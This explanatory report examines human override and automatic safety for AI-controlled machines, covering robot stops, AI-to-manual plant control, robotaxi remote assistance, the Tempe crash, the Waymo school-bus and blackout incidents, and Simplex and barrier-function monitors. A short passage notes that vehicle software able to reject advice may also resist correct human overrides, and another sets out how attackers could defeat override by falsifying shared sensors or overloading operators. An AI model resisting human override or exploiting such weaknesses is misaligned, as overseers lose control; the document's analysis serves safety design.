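A robot that holds a load may need a controlled stop because hard braking can tear the load from its grip. Suppose an arm moves a 20 kg part sideways at 1 m/s. If the brakes stop the arm in 0.05 s, the deceleration is 20 m/s², and the gripper must hold the part back with 20 × 20 = 400 N, about twice the part's weight. If the arm slows evenly over 0.25 s, the force is only 80 N. A gripper that can resist 250 N would keep the part only in the slower stop. That stop takes 12.5 cm instead of 2.5 cm, so the engineer has to add 10 cm to the separation distance. Grippers that use a vacuum pump or an electromagnet may drop their load when they lose power,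 so they need a separate supply or a mechanical lock, whatever the stop category.

A category 1 stop relies on the controller to slow the arm down, but the controller may itself have failed. Designers can add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the arm has slowed. With a delay of 0.5 s, an arm that keeps moving at 1 m/s after the stop command travels another 0.5 m before it loses power. The separation distance should allow for this 0.5 m, not just the 12.5 cm of a successful stop.

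Manufacturers disagree about stop category 2. *Stop Category*, by the sensor maker wenglor, rules it out for stopping a machine when there is danger and allows it only for changing the operating mode. Universal Robots uses it when a person approaches. The two positions are easier to reconcile if emergency stops, which must end with the power off, are distinguished from protective stops, which can leave the power on if a separate safety function checks that the arm stays still. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* is stricter and offers only categories 0 and 1 for both kinds of stop. According to Schneider Electric, the choice should depend on the risk assessment and what the machine has to do.

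### Switching a plant from AI to conventional or manual control

An operator who distrusts the AI, perhaps because of an alarm or an odd trend on the screen, can keep the plant running by switching to a conventional controller or manual control. A selector in the control system then connects the valve to whichever the operator chose and disconnects the AI. The AI can keep calculating, but its commands no longer reach the valve. It cannot overrule the operator as long as the selector is outside the AI software and the AI has no permission to change it.

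The plant's safety shutdown takes priority over both the AI and the operator's manual control. If an operator in manual mode could hold a fuel valve open during an emergency shutdown, manual control would bypass the shutdown.

Switching from AI to manual control can itself disturb the plant. Suppose the AI holds an inlet valve 62% open, while the manual control is still set to 40% from last week. The switch would close the valve by 22 percentage points, which could cause a pressure surge in the pipe. Engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer, in which the idle control follows the valve's actual position, so manual control starts at 62% and the operator adjusts it from there.

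Conventional controllers need one more step. A common type calculates the valve opening u as

u = K·e + I

The controller sets the valve opening to u = K·e + I, where e is the target level minus the measured level, K sets how strongly the valve responds to that error, and I is a running total built up from past errors. Suppose the valve is 62% open when the controller takes over, the target is 2.0 m, the level is 2.2 m and K is 20 percentage points per metre, so that K·e = −4 points. If I still has an old value of 45, the valve jumps from 62% to 41%. For a bumpless transfer, the controller sets I to 62 + 4 = 66 at the moment of switching, so u starts at 62%. Because the level is above the target, I then falls and the valve closes gradually.

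The target may also need to change gradually. If the AI ran a vessel at 8.5 bar and the conventional controller's target is 8 bar, engineers can let the target move from 8.5 to 8 bar over several minutes.

A bumpless transfer starts the conventional controller from the AI's last command, even if that command was the reason for switching. If the AI has wrongly closed a cooling valve, the valve is still closed when the conventional controller takes over. Opening it at 2 percentage points per second would take 50 s, but the pressure becomes dangerous within 40 s. Operators therefore also need a command that sends the valve straight to a preset safe position, even though this causes the sudden change that a bumpless transfer avoids.

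### Remote assistance and remote driving

When a vehicle has no driver on board, the person who helps it may be hundreds of miles away. California's rules distinguish a remote assistant, who gives a vehicle information, advice or a revised goal, from a remote driver, who performs at least part of the driving in real time, for example by steering or braking. A remote assistant may also tell the automated driving system that it needs to stop, but the system carries out the stop.

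The vehicle usually starts remote assistance. Waymo's agents respond to requests from its cars rather than watching them continuously, and Tesla's connect only when internal software assigns them a case. Remote assistance is therefore poor protection against adversarial errors. If a sticker keeps a car from detecting a stop sign, for example, nothing triggers a request for help.

Since July 2026, companies that apply for permits to test driverless cars in California have had to certify that emergency officials, such as police and firefighters, can reach remote staff within 30 seconds. Those staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

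### What seven companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the results on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The table combines the report's findings with the companies' letters. Latency here is the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and operator.

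| Company | Where operators work | One-way latency | Driving licence | Authority over the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | US | Advice only |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | US | Suggests or approves manoeuvres |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | US, except for a few staff with a physical disability | Approves plans or suggests paths |
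| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | US | Limited, structured advice |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | US, held for at least 3 years | Advice, and driving at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | US or Philippine | Advice, and a 2 mph prompt never used outside training |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms | US | Advice and suggested paths |

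The office treats the differences in latency as a serious risk because a dangerous situation can develop in tenths of a second. The companies reply that their vehicles avoid collisions without help. Their argument seems stronger for remote assistance. Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" in total, most of which must be the agent's thinking and typing. At 10 m/s, a vehicle travels 1 m during an extra 100 ms of latency but 50 m during a five-second wait, so it could not rely on such help to avoid a child, however fast the connection.

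Latency matters much more for remote driving. The office says research has found that remote driving can become dangerous at 300 ms. Tesla is the only one of the seven whose operators may drive the car directly, and it gave no latency figure. Its letter says in one place that operators can take control only at 2 mph or less, and in another that they do so only from a standstill. If the delay is 300 ms each way and the operator takes 1 s to react, a car at 10 mph (4.5 m/s) travels about 7 m before it starts to brake, and a car at 2 mph travels 1.4 m. Tesla says that it checks the connection quality first and that the automated driving system has to grant access, so the software can prevent an operator from taking control.

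Waymo's prompt is a borderline case of remote driving. It lets a specially trained agent in the United States move a stopped car forward at fixed steering angles to get it off a fast road and onto the shoulder. Waymo doesn't consider this remote driving, but the agent would decide how the car moves.

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local licence. The office objects that they haven't passed a US test of road rules. Waymo answers that it trains them in those rules, certifies them for each type of task and leaves the most complex work to staff in the United States. A foreign licence hardly matters when an agent checks whether a seat is clean, but it may matter when the right answer depends on American traffic law. On distance, Waymo points out that its two US locations are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. The office correctly replies that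 latency from the Philippines is still two-thirds higher, but this is weak evidence about safety if agents only give advice.

### How often operators intervene

All seven companies refused to say how often operators help their vehicles. May Mobility argued that its rate keeps changing and that companies count sessions differently, so a comparison could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and confidential information, and Tesla cited trade secrets. Aurora offered a confidential briefing. Waymo said that competitors could learn about its engineering progress, and that the number of requests isn't material because the car resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. Motional said that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and only 6% now, but it did not give the number of interactions.

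Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, suspects another motive. She argues in Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* that the figures would show "how not-capable these systems really are". Nobody outside the companies can check this, but the companies could address their own objections by agreeing on a common definition and publishing both the number of requests and the number of answers that changed what a vehicle did.

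Waymo's other figures are consistent with a wide range of session rates. It has about 70 agents on duty at a time, and its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 miles an hour. If each session took 30 seconds and every agent were always busy, they could handle 8,400 sessions an hour, about one every three miles. The true rate could be far lower, since agents may spend much of their time waiting.

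The rate matters for safety as well as for marketing. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. If vehicles receive advice N times, a share p of it is dangerous and the vehicle rejects a share r of that, then the number of times a vehicle follows dangerous advice is

N·p·(1 − r)

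Suppose one piece of advice in 1,000 is dangerous and vehicles reject 90% of dangerous advice. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would follow dangerous advice four times a week if it had one session every 100 miles, or about twice a year if it had one every 10,000 miles. None of the companies published how often advice is dangerous or how often vehicles reject dangerous advice.

### The claim that vehicles reject dangerous advice

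All seven companies told the senator's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox says its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the operator had seen an outdated picture. Waymo says it tests this ability with every software release, and points to a video in which a car waits for a cyclist before following a suggested path.

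A vehicle can reject a path when it detects a cyclist there. It has more difficulty checking the answer to a question its own software couldn't settle, such as whether a stopped bus is loading children. As a test of the companies' claim, the office cites a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car wrong information.

Software that can refuse a dangerous suggestion from a remote assistant could also refuse a correct one. If an adversarial error makes a car detect an obstacle that doesn't exist, an assistant who can see that the road is clear may be unable to make the car move. May Mobility says its agents are "incapable of overriding the vehicle".

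Markey asked NHTSA to investigate, and his office announced that he was preparing legislation on remote operators' location and qualifications, as well as latency and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In his letter to NHTSA, he conceded that remote operators are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup (Markey, 2026).

### Conditions for an effective override

An override needs a path to the actuator that doesn't pass through the AI. If an emergency stop button only sends a message to the computer that runs the AI, the button won't work when the program freezes. On one of its robot controllers, ABB connects hardware stops through two channels and lists them separately from the stops that a program can order. A remote assistant who tells a car to pull over has no separate path, because the automated driving system has to receive the message and act on it.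 When the connection fails completely, the companies rely on the vehicle to reach a safe stop by itself. The senator's office objects that the vehicle may have needed help because it couldn't stop safely by itself.

Any command that can arrive over a network needs authentication. MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) quotes Markey's letters to the companies, which warned that hostile actors who seized an overseas centre might gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". The replies suggest that intruders at six of the companies could at most give false advice or misuse limited functions such as Waymo's prompt, provided the vehicles enforce the limits their makers describe. Tesla and Waymo require operators to identify themselves with a hardware device as well as a login, and Waymo restricts each account to the tasks its holder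 is certified for. Designers can let anyone nearby use a machine's stop button but require authentication to restart the machine or to stop a whole fleet remotely.

Designers also have to specify what state the equipment stays in after a stop. For a robot, this includes whether the gripper stays closed and whether a trapped person can push the arm away. In a plant, each valve needs a set position if power fails, typically open for cooling water and closed for fuel. The AI must not resume by itself with a plan it made before the stop, because people may have moved into the machine's path.

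Finally, staff have to test the override regularly, because a stop circuit can fail without anyone noticing until they need it. If a circuit fails on average once in 20 years and each test reveals any failure, the circuit is out of action about λT/2 of the time, where λ is the failure rate and T is the interval between tests. This is 0.05 × 1/2 = 2.5% with yearly tests and 0.2% with monthly tests. People need practice too, particularly with tools they rarely use, such as Waymo's prompt. At least some tests should take place while the AI is running and sending the opposite command, since a test with the AI switched off can't show which command takes effect.

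## Why human override fails

A stop button with its own wire to the motor still depends on someone to press it. That person has to notice that something is wrong, judge what to do about it, and act before the harm occurs. If N, J and A stand for success at these three steps, then

P(override works) = P(N) · P(J given N) · P(A given N and J)

Suppose an operator notices 90% of dangerous outputs, judges 90% of those correctly, and acts in time on 80% of the ones she judges correctly. The override works with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65, so it fails about one time in three even though each step succeeds at least 80% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and no published study seems to have measured all three steps on the same machine.

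If the operator always noticed the hazard, the result would rise only to 0.72, while if she always acted in time, it would rise to 0.81. The steps also share the same few seconds. If a hazard leaves six seconds and the operator needs four to notice it, she has two left to judge and act. Training her to think more carefully could therefore improve her judgment but make the override worse by leaving her less time to act.

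### Noticing: the work that automation leaves over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the first problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper mainly about industrial process control. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask the same people to watch the automation and handle whatever the designers could not automate.

People are poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. In the classic 1940s experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

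An operator who rarely controls a plant by hand also loses the skill to do it, yet she takes over mainly when the plant is behaving abnormally and she needs more skill than usual. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault from her. If a tank starts to leak, the controller opens the inlet further to keep the level steady, so she sees nothing odd until the inlet is fully open and the level drops.

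Keeping people alert enough to override an AI remains difficult as the AI improves, and may become more difficult. A driver whose car makes a mistake every ten minutes has a reason to keep watching, but if the car makes one mistake in 500 hours, the driver will probably have stopped expecting it.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph with an operator behind the wheel. It struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

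| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down; from 3.9 s, an attentive driver would have had Herzberg in view |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle | Looking down |
| About 2 | | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car short of her |
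| 1.5 | Labels her "other" and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 s |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |
| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber's developers also had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although the company's operators reported encountering them occasionally.

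Uber made the operator the main protection in an emergency. The developers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so the software waited one second when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s². The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not signal to her that the wait had begun. When the wait ended, the software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limit. Its design did not allow it to brake hard just to lessen an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently.

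The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. This operator looked down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In about the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. If her eyes were on the road 66% of the time and the other two links were as reliable as in the opening example, the probability of a successful override would be 0.66 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.48. This estimate is somewhat too low, because a driver who glances away for half a second can still notice a hazard afterwards.

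The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also calls her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", the excessive trust that builds up when automation works trip after trip. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber had moved from two operators per car to one, and it did not properly supervise its operators, although it had the tools to do so. She was watching a television show, which is more than a lapse in vigilance, so the crash is weaker evidence for Mackworth's effect than people often assume. It better supports the conclusion that a company can't rely on operators to pay attention without checking that they do.

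Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, partly because the car's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly and the driver did not respond. The standard emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

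### Judging: automation bias and a wrong "No"

A person who notices a problem can still decide wrongly. One common reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of one's own evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in "Does automation bias decision-making?" (1999), using a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others had only the instruments. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring and missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong recommendations, even when these contradicted their training and instruments they knew to be accurate.

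Deferring to the aid is reasonable, at least when errors occur by chance. Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions correctly 99% of the time and a person answers correctly 95% of the time, independently. They disagree when only the person is wrong (0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95% of cases) or only the aid is wrong (0.01 × 0.95 = 0.95%), so the aid is right in about 84% of their disagreements. An operator who always overruled it would do more harm than good, but the operator is there to correct the aid when it is wrong.

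On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, drove past a stopped school bus after a remote human agent gave it a wrong answer. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus stopped at about 7:55 a.m. with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

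The NTSB has not explained why the agent gave the wrong answer. One guess is that the signals looked inactive because four human drivers had already passed the bus when the agent answered. The prompt's wording can't have helped, because it asked for a single yes or no to two questions (is it a school bus, and are its signals active?). The agent worked in the United States, so the dispute over Waymo's agents with foreign driving licences is not relevant here.

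The car was already doing the right thing before anyone intervened. The wrong "No" sent it past a bus that was picking up children, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have made an empty car wait briefly. It seems odd to give both answers the same authority when the consequences of a mistake differ this much.

Remote agents may account for only a small part of the school-bus problem. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The article doesn't include the number that involved a remote agent. Waymo said it had finished updating its software in November 2025, but most of the incidents came later. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy for 2,895 vehicles had worked.

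Austin's school district correctly judged that Waymo's cars were a danger around school buses, but could not act on it. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* recounts that the district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Koopman's rough estimate is that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times as likely as human drivers to break school-bus rules. Waymo has maintained that its cars did better than human drivers even before the fixes. Whoever is right, the district could only make a request because it had no override.

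### Acting in time: takeover times

Researchers have studied human takeover most closely in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, pooled 129 studies. Takeover time is measured from when the car requests a takeover, or when something happens on the road that calls for one, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button.

The review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports mean takeover times from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, with an average of 2.72 s. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which reused the data, found only one value above 8.7 s and dropped it as an outlier. The ten seconds that UN Regulation No. 157 normally allows therefore seem to cover almost all of these times.

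But each of these values is an average over all the drivers in one experimental condition. A condition with a mean of 3 s may include several drivers who needed 6 s, and the pooled figures don't show them. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that most research on modelling takeovers still mainly reports averages.

A rough calculation shows how far individual takeover times can differ from the mean. It assumes a mean of 2.72 s, a standard deviation of 1.5 s and a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. The standard deviation is not a measured value.

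| Time available | Drivers who are too late |
|---|---|
| 2.72 s (the mean) | 40% |
| 5 s | 7.5% |
| 10 s | 0.3% |

If an engineer allowed only the mean response time, two drivers in five would respond too late. With a million takeover requests a year, about 3,000 (0.3%) would still have no response after ten seconds, and the car would have to bring itself to a stop.

Takeover time depends on the conditions as much as on the driver. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found longer takeover times when people held a device or did something that occupied their eyes, and shorter ones when the situation was urgent or the request came as a sound or vibration. Road data can show shorter times than the pooled average. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reports 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers, with each manufacturer's mean between 0.83 s and 3.10 s. Such figures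 probably come from paid test drivers who were expecting trouble, so they are a poor guide to how quickly an owner who is answering an email would take over.

A fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 s before impact and the operator began to steer 0.02 s before impact. Measured from the alert, her takeover time was 0.18 s, shorter than any mean in the meta-analysis. But she had looked up before the alert, and she steered far too late to affect the outcome. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* cites earlier work on how mental load and understanding of the scene also affect whether a takeover is safe. A driver who grabs the wheel at once but doesn't know that a lorry is alongside may swerve into it.

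### Workload: the San Francisco blackout

So far, each person has had one machine to watch. A remote agent serves many machines, and a single event can leave all of them needing help at once.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a confirmation request before crossing. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

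Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities commission that its cars coped well for the first few hours after traffic signals began to fail at about noon. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at the intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, Waymo's staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the car manually. The total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

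The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. According to its summary of a March 2026 city hearing, at least three Waymo vehicles got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

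City staff could not easily reach anyone who could move the cars. The head of the city's emergency department told the hearing that staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. She also said that trouble with the cars began almost immediately, which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's account of a smooth afternoon. A Waymo manager said the company had not cancelled trips at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

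CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that the cars had lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention the loss of contact. Koopman, quoted in Fortune, likewise saw no software failure in the cars. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having trouble.

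Experts disagree about the remedy. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings calls for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that less human interference would make the cars safer, since they could have pulled over without help. Waymo has mostly taken Riggs's approach. It can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests to remote staff, and a sudden rise in requests about dead signals triggers an internal alert. At the hearing, it also described a triage system and more training for hotline staff, but would not say when it would add capacity. Sending fewer requests shortens the queues, but it also means that no person checks crossings the company once thought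 worth checking.

### How a queue outgrows its staff

A backlog builds up fast when requests arrive faster than agents can handle them. Suppose 40 agents handle two requests a minute each, or 80 in total. Normally 40 requests arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. Then a blackout raises demand to 120 a minute, and the queue grows by 120 − 80 = 40 every minute. After 15 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 600/80 = 7.5 minutes. If demand then falls back to 40 a minute, the agents need another 15 minutes to clear the queue.

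Real queues can behave worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith notes that pictures of the blackout show some robotaxis blocking others. He speculates that poor handling of requests could make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of agents alone would cause. For example, if stuck cars block others so that every ten waiting requests produce one extra request a minute, the queue Q grows at a rate of 40 + 0.1·Q per minute and reaches Q = 400·(e^(0.1t) − 1) after t minutes.

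| Minutes after the surge | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request | Requests waiting if stuck cars cause more | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 2.5 min | 259 | 3.2 min |
| 10 | 400 | 5 min | 687 | 8.6 min |
| 15 | 600 | 7.5 min | 1,393 | 17.4 min |

In the second case, the queue may not recover when the blackout ends. At normal demand, the agents can handle 40 more requests a minute than they receive, just enough for the extra requests from 400 waiting cars. Beyond 400, the queue keeps growing even after demand from outside the queue returns to normal, until the company takes cars off the road or every car is stuck. In the model, the queue passes 400 cars after about seven minutes. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began. Nobody outside the company knows how its real queue behaved, but the model supports Koopman's view that stopping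 early matters more than stopping completely.

Adding 20 agents would also prevent the queue, if the company could find them within minutes. Alternatively, the agents already on duty could spend only 20 seconds on each request, which would raise capacity to 120 requests a minute, but they might make more mistakes. If the error rate rose from one in 1,000 to one in 200, the number of wrong answers would rise from about five an hour to 36, and any of them could be another mistaken "No" about a school bus.

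### Why deliberate manipulation is worse than chance

Chance failures seldom coincide. If an AI misreads a situation 1% of the time and the operator's display is independently misleading 1% of the time, both go wrong together once in 10,000 times. But an attacker who falsifies a sensor that feeds both the AI and the display makes them fail together every time the attack works. The operator then sees a normal screen, so her chance of noticing the error drops to nearly zero, however alert she is. Stuxnet hid the damage to Iran's centrifuges from their operators in this way.

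Manipulation also reverses the argument for trusting a reliable aid. The aid in the earlier example was right in 84% of its disagreements with the person because it was right 99% of the time overall. Suppose an attack makes it wrong in half of the cases that matter. The person alone is then wrong in 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5% of those cases and the aid alone is wrong in 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5%, so the person is right in 95% of the disagreements. An operator who has learned from years of normal operation to defer to the aid will still defer when it is usually the one in error, and her screen may show no sign that the odds have changed.

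An attacker may be able to defeat human override by overloading the operators, without deceiving them. The San Francisco blackout overloaded Waymo's human agents although nobody had tampered with the cars' software. Anyone able to make many machines uncertain at once could have a similar effect, and could choose a time when few staff are on duty. An urgent request might then wait behind hundreds of harmless ones. Sorting requests by urgency helps, but the software that does the sorting may be using the same false data that triggered the requests.

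False alarms weaken human override gradually. If an operator normally sees one false alarm for every real one, she has good reason to check each alarm. With 18 more false alarms for every real one, only one alarm in 20 is real. She will probably check less carefully or ask for a higher alarm threshold, which would also suppress some real alarms.

If the screen shows false readings, more alertness or better training with that screen would not help the operator much. The operator needs an independent check of the kind that would reveal a frozen tank reading.

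### When people have prevented harm

Investigators write long reports about failed overrides, but when a driver brakes in time, the only record is usually a line in a log. We therefore can't tell from the Tempe and Austin cases how often override works. Better evidence would have to come from the intervention figures that the robotaxi companies withhold.

The Tempe operator responded well when an alert prompted her. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car signalled that its automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 3.5 s of the first radar detection would have stopped the car short of Herzberg. An alert at first detection, followed by another three-second response, might just have prevented the crash. But at that point the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle on a different path, and operators would soon have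 learned to ignore an alert that sounded for every such object. In another incident with one of Uber's test cars, an oncoming vehicle entered its lane, and the operator took control and steered away. The car hit a parked car, which was presumably a better outcome than hitting the oncoming vehicle.

Plant operators often have more time than drivers to intervene. In February 2021, an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setpoint for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical, jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million and immediately put it back. Officials blamed an intruder, but a former city manager later said that an employee had probably caused the change by mistake. Either way, the override worked because the display was accurate, the value was obviously wrong, and one simple action reversed it. The operator might well have missed a smaller change, such as a rise from 100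 to 130.

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX caused an automatic function, which did not use AI, to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The crew used cutout switches to turn off the motor that the function controlled, then flew on to Jakarta by hand. The next morning, false readings triggered the same function in the same aircraft. A new crew counteracted it for several minutes but did not use the switches, and all 189 people on board died. Both crews had the switches within reach, but the first also had a third pilot in the cockpit, who was not flying and could concentrate on working out what was wrong.

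## Automatic limits, backup controllers and safe stops

When a hazard develops too fast for a person to respond, the machine needs automatic protection. It can keep the AI's commands within limits, hand control to a simpler controller or stop the machine. All three methods depend on correctly measuring what the machine is doing, and all three can cause harm if triggered at the wrong moment.

### The Simplex architecture

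In the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller, which may be a neural network, runs the machine in normal operation. A simpler safe controller, whose behaviour engineers can verify, stands by. A runtime monitor checks the machine's state and switches to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent an accident.

The safe controller doesn't have to do the AI's job. A delivery robot's safe controller may only be able to brake, which makes it much easier to verify than software that finds a route through a crowd. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies Simplex to machines that use large general-purpose models, treats this difference as fundamental to the design.

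The monitor has to switch to the backup controller well before anything visibly goes wrong. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 mph. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which the car can still stop in time.

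They also describe a system in service that treats a human pilot as the unverified controller. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had judged the danger correctly but could only radio the student, who was unconscious.

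The rule for switching from a neural network to a safe controller can be short. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), a small network balanced an upright pendulum on a rotating arm. Every 2 ms, a monitor combined the angles and speeds of the arm and pendulum into a single instability index. While the index was below 1, the safe controller could still recover the pendulum. When the index reached 1, the monitor switched to the safe controller, and it returned control to the network only after the index dropped below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching back and forth.

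The monitor checked the pendulum's current state, not the state that the network's next command would produce, so a single very bad command could have pushed the pendulum beyond recovery between two checks. Nesti and colleagues accepted this risk because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and the problem never occurred in their tests, but they advise other designers to allow for it.

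Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the safe controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. They added rules for returning control to the AI and for retraining the network after it produces a potentially unsafe command. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced the advance proof of the safe controller with checks during operation, so even the backup can be a neural network.

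### Control barrier functions

A car that can only switch between the AI's command and full braking will give its passengers a rough ride. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set with a function h(x) of the machine's state x. The function is positive inside the set and zero on its edge, so it measures the remaining margin. A command u is acceptable if

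ḣ(x,u) ≥ −αh(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. If α is 1 per second, a margin of 20 m may shrink at up to 20 m/s and a margin of 2 m at up to 2 m/s. A margin of zero may not shrink at all.

Take a car at speed v that is a distance s from a stationary obstacle and can brake at up to 7 m/s². The distance alone won't serve as h, because a car 1 m from the obstacle still has a positive distance even if it can't stop. Ames and colleagues show how to build h from a backup manoeuvre. Here, h is the distance that would remain if the car braked fully from now on:

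h = s − v²/(2·7)

Let u be the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. The margin then changes at the rate ḣ = −v − v·u/7. Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives the highest permitted acceleration:

u ≤ 7·(αh/v − 1)

The table applies this rule to a car at 20 m/s, with α = 1 per second and a faulty AI commanding an acceleration of 1 m/s².

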